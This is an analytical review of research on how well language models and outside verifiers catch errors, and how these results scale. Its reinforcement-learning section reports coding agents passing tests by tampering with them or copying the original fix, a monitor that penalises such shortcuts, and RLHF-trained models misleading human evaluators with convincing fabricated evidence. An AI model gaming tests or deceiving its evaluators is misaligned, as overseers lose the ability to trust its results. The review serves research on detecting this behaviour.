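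Self-checking can make the surviving errors subtler only if it removes many errors, and most rechecks remove none. In *First Try Matters* (2025), everything after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, averaged over eight models. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which used GPT-5 to classify rechecks, also reports that they seldom lead to a correction.

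Gains this small would hardly change the mix of errors. Suppose a model's first answers are wrong 40% of the time, with the same split of obvious and subtle errors as before. If rechecking lowered that rate by 3.5 points by fixing only obvious errors, an outside verifier's detection rate would fall only from 69% to 67%. Self-checking can still matter if most of it happens before the first candidate answer, when a model may abandon a bad approach halfway through. *First Try Matters* doesn't measure that, and a keyword count doesn't show how many errors this earlier checking removes.

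The pattern across families has other possible explanations. With only four families, anything else that distinguishes Qwen3 and DeepSeek from the older two would fit equally well. Lu and colleagues also stopped every output at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer, which filtered out attempts that a reasoning model had not finished by then.

The relevant figures are how often other model families catch Qwen3's and DeepSeek's errors. The large gains when Qwen3 and DeepSeek verify other families don't show this, because they are gains on other models' answers. A more direct experiment would suppress self-checking, for example with NoWait, an existing method that prevents a model from producing any of 17 listed words. If an outside verifier caught more errors in answers written under that ban, on the same problems, self-checking would be a good explanation. The model might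 still check itself in other words, though, so a null result would be harder to interpret.

### Training against a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Errors that the verifier rejects become rarer, as they do with filtering, but training can also make accepted errors more common.

Suppose a model's answers are 60% correct, 28% obviously wrong and 12% subtly wrong. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its next answers would be 81% correct, 4% obviously wrong and 14% subtly wrong. Subtle errors would become more frequent even though accuracy improved. In later rounds they would slowly decline, because the verifier accepts them a little less often than correct answers.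 If the verifier always accepted a particular error, the ratio of that error to correct answers would nearly triple in ten rounds.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on the error's frequency than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can stall it or make it collapse. A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training.

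The Qwen team at Alibaba make a broader version of this argument in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Tests, scoring rubrics and AI judges only approximate what the user wants, and a model in training learns to exploit the difference. They conclude that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too.

Their clearest measurements come from coding agents rewarded when their changes to a program pass its tests. Some agents passed by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. The team compared models trained with and without a monitor that inspects the agent's actions and penalises such shortcuts. In the table, the first column is the sum of the other two, which are averages over three benchmarks.

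| | Passed the tests | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| Trained with the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

The unmonitored model looks almost eight points better if judged only by the tests. During its training, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

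These figures aren't false acceptance rates, because a fix copied from the original developers may be correct. By the team's own argument, the 0.6% is also likely to be too low, because it comes from the same kind of monitor that the model trained against, and the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. The team keeps adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor, which reduces the problem.

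Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, show that a verifier can greatly underestimate a model's error rate. A small Qwen model answered grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the small model trained on corrections to the rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Their theory predicts that this training can't reduce the error rate much below the share of answers that start out both wrong and accepted, which would be 12% in the example above. They couldn't confirm this on real models because the training made the small models worse. The experiment is good evidence that a verifier can miss a decline in a model's performance, but it doesn't show that training selects for subtle errors.

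#### Checking more as the generator improves

Shao and colleagues tried to keep their proof verifier ahead of their proof writer by using more computation for checking. As the proof writer improved, it produced flawed proofs that the verifier could miss in a single attempt, so they ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had a model check whether the problems it reported were real. If the model confirmed enough of the reports, the proof received the lowest score those reports supported. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. They used these labels to train a better verifier, and in the last two rounds of training the labels replaced human ones entirely.

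More verification attempts help with errors the verifier sometimes catches. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of catching an error, eight attempts catch it 83% of the time. An error the verifier never catches survives any number of attempts, and this procedure then labels the flawed proof as correct and trains the next verifier on it. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no detection rates for proofs from successive generators, so their results don't show how well the verifier kept up with them.

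The final system clearly learned to write sound proofs. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are much better evidence than its lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on an in-house problem set, where the final verifier from its own training scored the proofs.

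#### Human evaluators

The verifier can also be a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings and then trains the language model to score well on it. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

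| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks but got better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. In programming, training rewarded programs that passed each problem's two simplest tests. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the evaluators' own tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

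*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the story. Training could therefore hardly teach or reward correct answers. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

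Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also have incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. It is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but reasonable evidence of what happens when training rewards answers that the verifier can't properly check.

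### Errors fitted to one verifier

An error that gets past the training verifier may be hard for any verifier to catch, or it may exploit a weakness that only this one has. To find out which, an experimenter needs a held-out verifier, one not used in training. Both verifiers then judge wrong answers the model gave to the same problems before and after training.

| | Before training | After, if the errors are fitted to one verifier | After, if the errors are subtle for both |
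|---|---|---|---|
| Training verifier's detection rate | 69% | 36% | 36% |
| Held-out verifier's detection rate | 69% | 69% | 36% |

Real results will usually lie in between. If the held-out verifier fell to 58%, it would share 11 of the training verifier's 33 lost points. Recognition rates should be reported with these figures, because both verifiers may just have become more lenient toward the trained model's style. The same comparison works for self-checking, with the generator as the training verifier and another model as the held-out one.

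Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a verifier that awarded credit for each item on a checklist. Three stronger models from different companies, none of them used in the training, judged the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a new credit as wrong if all three rejected it.

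With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the share of newly credited answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Many of the apparent gains under GPT-4o-mini were therefore errors that better verifiers could catch.

This share isn't a false acceptance rate, and it can rise just because the genuine improvements run out. But on a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, so some of the later training made the model worse.

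Held-out verifiers can also share a weakness with the training verifier. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a requirement, in nearly the same proportions. The checklists caused a further problem because they mostly rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model even when the training verifier was strong, while judges who rated the answers without them preferred the original model.

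A good held-out verifier should therefore differ in what it examines as well as in who made it. In Wen and colleagues' study, the full set of about 34 tests per problem exposed program errors that the evaluators' few simple tests missed. The Qwen team found that when a judge of web pages saw only code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. Code length stayed stable and test scores were higher when the judge also used recordings of the pages in operation.

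For the same reason, a verifier that helped train some of the generators is a poor choice for a fixed-verifier comparison. Its detection rate could fall across the series because training had taught the later models to make errors it misses, even if those errors were no harder for anyone else to catch.

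## Reading published trends across model scale

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. They fine-tuned five language models on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in these summaries. Because the models had different pretraining data, the researchers ranked them by their loss after fine-tuning (how badly they predict human-written examples) instead of by parameter count.

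The main chart is a grid in which each of five models criticises summaries by all five. Labellers counted a critique as helpful if it pointed out a real shortcoming. Larger models wrote helpful critiques of any given model's summaries more often, but their own summaries drew fewer helpful critiques from any given critic. Along the diagonal, where each model criticises its own summaries, the share of helpful critiques rose with model size, so here the critics improved faster than the flaws became harder to find.

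The score covers only flawed summaries, and every critic had to write a critique. It therefore resembles a detection rate that also requires naming the flaw. There is no matching recognition rate for sound summaries, so a critic that objected to every summary would not be penalized.

The grid also leaves out summaries whose flaws the labellers missed, and they missed many. On the best model's summaries of longer texts, labellers found flaws in 54% when working alone and in 78% when they could also read critiques by the same model. If all those flaws were real, labellers working alone missed about three in ten flawed summaries. A second test suggests that most of the extra objections were valid, though some may have been wrong. In that test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, so they knew the main flaw in each. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help,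 and the writers considered about the same share of all objections valid in both cases (73% and 71%). If larger models produce more of the flaws that labellers miss, their summaries are even harder to criticise than the grid shows.

Saunders and colleagues also tried four tasks that a program can grade, including six-digit addition and sorting words alphabetically. The trend was similar but less consistent, and they saw no strong reason to consider it fundamental. They said the trend might disappear if models were trained with reinforcement learning to produce both the answers and the critiques.

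### Choosing between two answers

The same paper scores generation, discrimination and critique on one scale of answer quality. The generation score is the average quality of a model's answers. For discrimination, the model writes several answers and keeps the one it considers least likely to be flawed. For critique, the model critiques each answer, a human rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the mildest critique is kept. The gaps are the differences between these scores.

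For the main results, Saunders and colleagues had the models choose between two answers. Accuracy at labelling answers "flawed" or "not flawed" would have depended on how often each generator's answers were flawed, which varied a lot between models. Choosing between two answers also requires no threshold for calling an answer flawed. Because both answers respond to the same question, a discriminator can't score higher by detecting which questions are hard. Detecting hard questions can raise a score noticeably. On a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found that a verifier's ROC area was 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task.

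The score is a win rate against an ordinary answer from the same generator, which puts generating at 50% for every model size. With *N* answers to choose from, the highest possible win rate is:

> 1 − 1/(2*N*)

The ordinary answer is one of the *N* candidates, so a perfect judge picks it with probability 1/*N*, which counts as half a win. Otherwise the judge picks a better answer. With two candidates, the highest possible win rate is 75%. It would be only 67% against a fresh third answer, because the fresh answer would be the best of the three a third of the time.

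The 75% ceiling assumes that one answer is always better than the other. Labellers sometimes declared a tie, which lowers it. On tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, ties are common and the base rate matters again. If a generator gets each question right with probability *p*, a perfect judge's win rate is:

> 50% + *p*(1 − *p*)/2

A perfect judge would score 62.5% when the generator is right half the time and 54.5% when it is right 90% of the time, so the judge would appear to get worse as the generator improved. Saunders and colleagues plot the perfect judge's score for these tasks, so readers can compare each model's score with the highest it could have reached.

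On the summaries, discriminating and critiquing both beat generating, and both leads may have grown slightly with scale. Discriminating also beat critiquing by about the same margin at every model size, so models of all sizes seemed to recognise some poor answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them. On addition and reading comprehension, critiquing beat discriminating, possibly because a perfect checker vetted each critique but not the discriminator's judgments.

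Self-criticism appears to improve clearly when measured by helpfulness scores, but at most a little when measured by the gaps. Ties could explain part of this difference, because two summaries by a strong model may more often be equally good. A critique can also be helpful without helping anyone choose, since it may point out a minor flaw in the better answer. The trend for critiques was no clearer when choosing among more answers. The gain didn't grow with model size, and choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four.

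### The relative gap and pretraining compute

Song and colleagues made the best-known claim that the gap grows with scale. They drew 128 answers per problem from each base model, meaning a model with no post-training. Each model then judged each of its own answers once, by giving a probability that the answer was correct, writing a short justification that ended in a verdict or a mark out of 10, or comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

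On grade-school and competition maths, the relative gap rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute under some of these methods, especially the mark out of 10. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The paper calls the rise monotonic, but its table of grade-school results for 21 models has exceptions. In the Qwen-1.5 family, with a pass mark of 8, the relative gap falls from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion. With a pass mark of 9, it falls from 8.1% to −0.4%. With the probability method, filtering makes the family's 14-billion model's answers worse, though it improves those of the 7-billion model.

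The tables also contradict the paper's statement that the smallest models can't improve themselves under almost all methods. The statement is true of the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but the smallest Qwen-2 model has a positive absolute gap under seven of the eight methods and settings, including 4.6 points under one of them. Qi and colleagues also cite other studies in which models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters improved themselves.

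#### How much of the rise comes from accuracy

The relative gap rises with the generator's accuracy even if the verifier's rates stay the same, so part of the trend needs no improvement in checking. Song and colleagues don't estimate that part, but their tables allow a rough calculation. The formula for the relative gap depends only on the base rate *p* and on *k*, the recognition rate divided by the false acceptance rate:

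> relative gap = *p*(*k* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*k* − 1))

Qwen-1.5-1.8B solves 32.8% of the problems and has a relative gap of 3.1%, which gives a *k* of about 1.10. Qwen-1.5-72B solves 74.6%. With the same *k*, its relative gap would be 6.8%, but the reported gap is 15.0%. Higher accuracy alone would therefore account for 3.7 points, or 31%, of the 11.9-point rise.

The next table repeats this calculation for each family, using the mark out of 10 with a pass mark of 8. The last two columns are calculations that don't appear in the paper. Each row starts with the smallest model that has a positive relative gap.

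| Models | Accuracy | Reported relative gap | Gap for the larger model if only accuracy had changed | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 1.8B to 72B | 33% to 75% | 3.1% to 15.0% | 6.8% | 31% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B to 72B | 26% to 82% | 1.6% to 14.3% | 4.8% | 25% |
| Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 12% to 48% | 0.4% to 12.2% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Llama-3, 8B to 70B | 46% to 74% | 6.2% to 13.2% | 9.6% | 49% |
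| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 49% to 72% | 7.0% to 12.7% | 9.9% | 51% |
| Yi-1.5, 6B to 34B | 56% to 74% | 6.6% to 16.7% | 8.6% | 20% |

Accuracy alone would produce between a tenth and a half of the rise, so most of it reflects a higher *k*, which is a real improvement in how well models filter their own answers. This improvement is more impressive because the larger models were probably filtering subtler errors.

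The improvement is uneven, though, which a straight line against log compute doesn't show. From Qwen-2-1.5B to Qwen-2-72B, the relative gap rose from 10.0% to 14.3%, but higher accuracy alone would have raised it to 15.6%. From Qwen-1.5-4B to 32B, it rose from 6.9% to 8.4%, but accuracy alone would have raised it to 9.4%. Much of the growth in *k* comes from very small models that can barely check at all, and in Qwen-1.5 also from the last step, between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

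The formula treats all answers as one pool, while the reported gaps for this method are averages over problems. This difference matters less when *k* is close to 1, because a problem's relative gap is then almost proportional to the model's accuracy on it, so the average gap depends mainly on average accuracy. Problems that a model always solves have no relative gap, and larger models have more of these problems, so the estimates for larger models are more likely too high than too low.

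The formula does not suit filters that keep a fixed share of each problem's answers, such as the top fifth by score, because their recognition and false acceptance rates have to change with the base rate. If 10 of 100 answers are right, even a perfect verifier that has to keep 20 must keep 10 wrong ones, so its relative gap is 44%. If 20 or more are right, the gap can reach 100%. The table therefore uses a fixed pass mark.

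The paper also seems to calculate relative gaps in two ways. It defines the relative gap as an average over problems, but for 17 of the 21 models, the probability method's figures equal the absolute gap divided by the overall error rate, allowing for rounding. The figures for marks out of 10 don't fit this formula, which would change Qwen-1.5-72B's 15.0% to 9.7%. The gap still rises with model size in most cases, but the heights of the lines can't be compared across checking methods.

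#### Changing one model at a time

Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. For a fixed generator, the absolute gap rose as the verifier got larger. The base rate can't explain this, because every verifier filtered the same generator's answers. For a fixed verifier, the gap fell as the generator got larger, which they attribute to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect.

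For Qwen-2, the base rate could explain some of the fall, because accuracy rises from 26% to 82% and the largest generator makes few errors for the verifier to remove. The Llama-2 result is better evidence because those models solve between 12% and 48% of the grade-school problems, a range in which the absolute gap would normally rise. If all problems were equally hard, a verifier with a constant *k* of 1.1 would add 1.0 percentage point for the smallest generator and 2.4 for the largest. The expected rise would be smaller if difficulty varied widely, but a fall still suggests that the verifier was worse at separating the larger models' right and wrong answers.

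### Trivia, Sudoku and repeated rounds

On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than one point. Song and colleagues conclude that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. But here they used only the probability method, which failed for some medium-sized models in maths. The threshold for one filter is also unclear, because the paper gives the same results twice, once as keeping answers above the 0.8 quantile and once above the 0.2 quantile. If the filter kept four-fifths of the answers, even a perfect verifier could have raised 41% accuracy to no more than 52%. The near-zero gaps are still far below what that limit allows, but they are weak evidence that no method of checking would help.

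Four-by-four Sudoku puzzles gave almost the opposite result. Most models solved fewer than 3% and gained little or nothing from filtering. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.6, compared with about 1.2 for the same model on grade-school maths. Sudoku therefore seems much easier to check than to solve, but only for a model that can follow the checking procedure. A trend line through these results would mostly show which models performed above near zero.

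The gap also shrank when models trained on their own filtered answers. For Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on grade-school maths, at about the same rate for every size. This is probably because the remaining mistakes mostly passed the models' own filter.

A further test with the 7-billion-parameter model supports this explanation. Over successive rounds, the model became less likely to find a right answer within a large number of attempts, because it settled on wrong answers to some problems. This also happened when the stronger 72-billion-parameter model did the filtering, but not when the answer key was used. The timing of a measurement therefore matters, because the same model can have a clear gap before such training and almost none afterwards.

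### Why newer models seem to gain less

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found minimal gains when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked their own answers, and larger gains for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 models. The paper notes that this appears to contradict the rising trend reported by Song and colleagues. Lu and colleagues point out that Song's study used older models, and suggest that newer models already check their work while solving a problem.

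Much of the conflict comes from the score. Lu and colleagues measure an absolute gap, and Song and colleagues found no trend in the absolute gap either. Their four Qwen-2 models show how different the two scores look:

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 49% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
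| 72B | 82% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

Someone who saw only the third column would conclude that self-checking stops improving after 1.5 billion parameters. The newer models in the later study are also better at solving the problems, so they have less room for an absolute gain.

The score can't explain everything, because Lu and colleagues also found that better solvers accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, a share that doesn't depend on the base rate. Larger models also rejected fewer correct answers, so part of the effect may be general leniency. To show whether the filter itself got weaker, Lu and colleagues could publish the factor by which it changes the odds that an answer is correct. They can calculate this from the solving accuracy and precision they already have.

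Post-training is a plausible second cause. Song and colleagues repeated part of their study on post-trained models and found no scaling trend for Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct, even in the relative gap. Llama-2-Chat did show a trend, but it was based on only three models. Qwen-1.5-Chat is an old model, so the trend can disappear without newer reasoning models. Lu and colleagues measured smaller self-checking gains in Qwen models after post-training, which is consistent with this explanation, though the models' higher accuracy would shrink an absolute gap anyway.

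Post-training is too broad an explanation, however, since Qwen2.5 and Llama3 had it too and still gained from checking themselves. The behavior that training rewards probably matters more. On questions about images, *Guided Verifier* (2026) tested a model as its own verifier at several points over 240 steps of reasoning training, and the model's verification didn't improve in step with its reasoning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), three models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them.

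Some developers now train models to check their own work as well as to solve problems. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) states that advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own work, and the model's developers added a self-checking phase to reinforcement learning. Comparisons between model generations therefore also reflect differences in training, which can't be separated out using the published results. The difference in scores is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting trends, and reasoning training probably contributed to the small gains in the newest models.

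### Trend studies from 2026

The later studies extend some of these findings but do not settle the disagreement. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) kept the verifiers fixed and varied the generator. Three small commercial models judged answers by seven generators, from Llama-3.1-8B to Grok 4, on five benchmarks. The verifiers saw each answer first by itself and then with the generator's explanation, and judged it both times.

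The score is the verifiers' average accuracy when given the explanation, with equal weight on four groups defined by whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was correct. This removes the advantage of accepting everything and partly adjusts for how hard each answer is to judge. The most accurate generators tended to get the lowest scores on all five benchmarks, mainly because of wrong answers. This result agrees with the fall in detection that Zhou and colleagues measured, and extends it to some stronger generators.

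The equal weighting makes verifier scores unstable for the strongest generators, because they make so few mistakes. With 200 questions per benchmark, a generator that is 95% accurate makes ten mistakes. If a verifier catches eight of them from the answer alone, the other two form a separate group, and changing the verdict on one of them moves that verifier's score by 12.5 points. The generators also fail on different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. The consistency across benchmarks is reassuring, but the exact ranking of the best models isn't very reliable.

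Zhu and colleagues also followed two open models through post-training, which is a cleaner comparison because model size stays the same. The models' accuracy rose a lot, by up to 56 points on grade-school maths, while the verifiers' scores changed little. But the verifiers' scores on wrong answers fell at one stage, when the models were trained on which of two responses people preferred. When the verifiers had first accepted a wrong maths answer from Tulu-3.1-8B, the explanation led them to the right verdict 72% of the time before this stage and 60% after it.

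Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong explanations more fluent and so more convincing. But rewording the explanations in a different style didn't help verifiers catch errors, so training may have changed more than their style. It may also have changed which problems the model gets wrong. Either way, post-training can make a generator's errors harder to catch without increasing its size, which would reduce the gains from self-checking unless the model also got better at checking.

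Most other recent evidence on self-checking covers few model sizes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found no simple relationship between parameter count and reliable self-checking. Qwen-7B checked itself more reliably than Qwen-1.5B, but a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters wasn't as reliable as Qwen-7B. The paper rightly says that its range of models is too small to establish a scaling law.

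*FABSVer* (2026) trained models of three sizes to answer problems and judge their own answers. The reward for judging was much higher than the reward for answering at 1.5 billion parameters, but the difference was much smaller at 7 billion. *FABSVer* interprets the smaller difference as a sign that larger models are naturally better at checking. The difference could also be smaller because larger models solve more problems, leaving fewer wrong answers on which judging can earn more reward than answering. Early in training, the two rewards were nearly identical, as they would be if the models accepted all their answers.

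*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) treats the trend in Song and colleagues as established and predicts that larger models will gain more from training on their own comparisons of answers. Its trained models beat their untrained versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. These results are encouraging for the training method but are indirect evidence about the verification gap, because the win rate also depends on how well each model learns from its own judgments, and the original trend concerned the relative gap on problems with known answers.

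*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) adds evidence from much newer models in favor of outside verifiers. On all seven benchmarks, selecting answers by agreement among models from other families worked better than having DeepSeek-V3.2 judge its own. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.8 also provided a useful signal on answers from a Qwen3 model. These results don't justify the paper's conclusion that a model can't judge its own candidates. A panel may win because it has several members, and a model that loses to it may still improve its own answers. A single outside model of similar ability would be a fairer comparison, and testing one at several sizes would show whether the advantage grows with scale.
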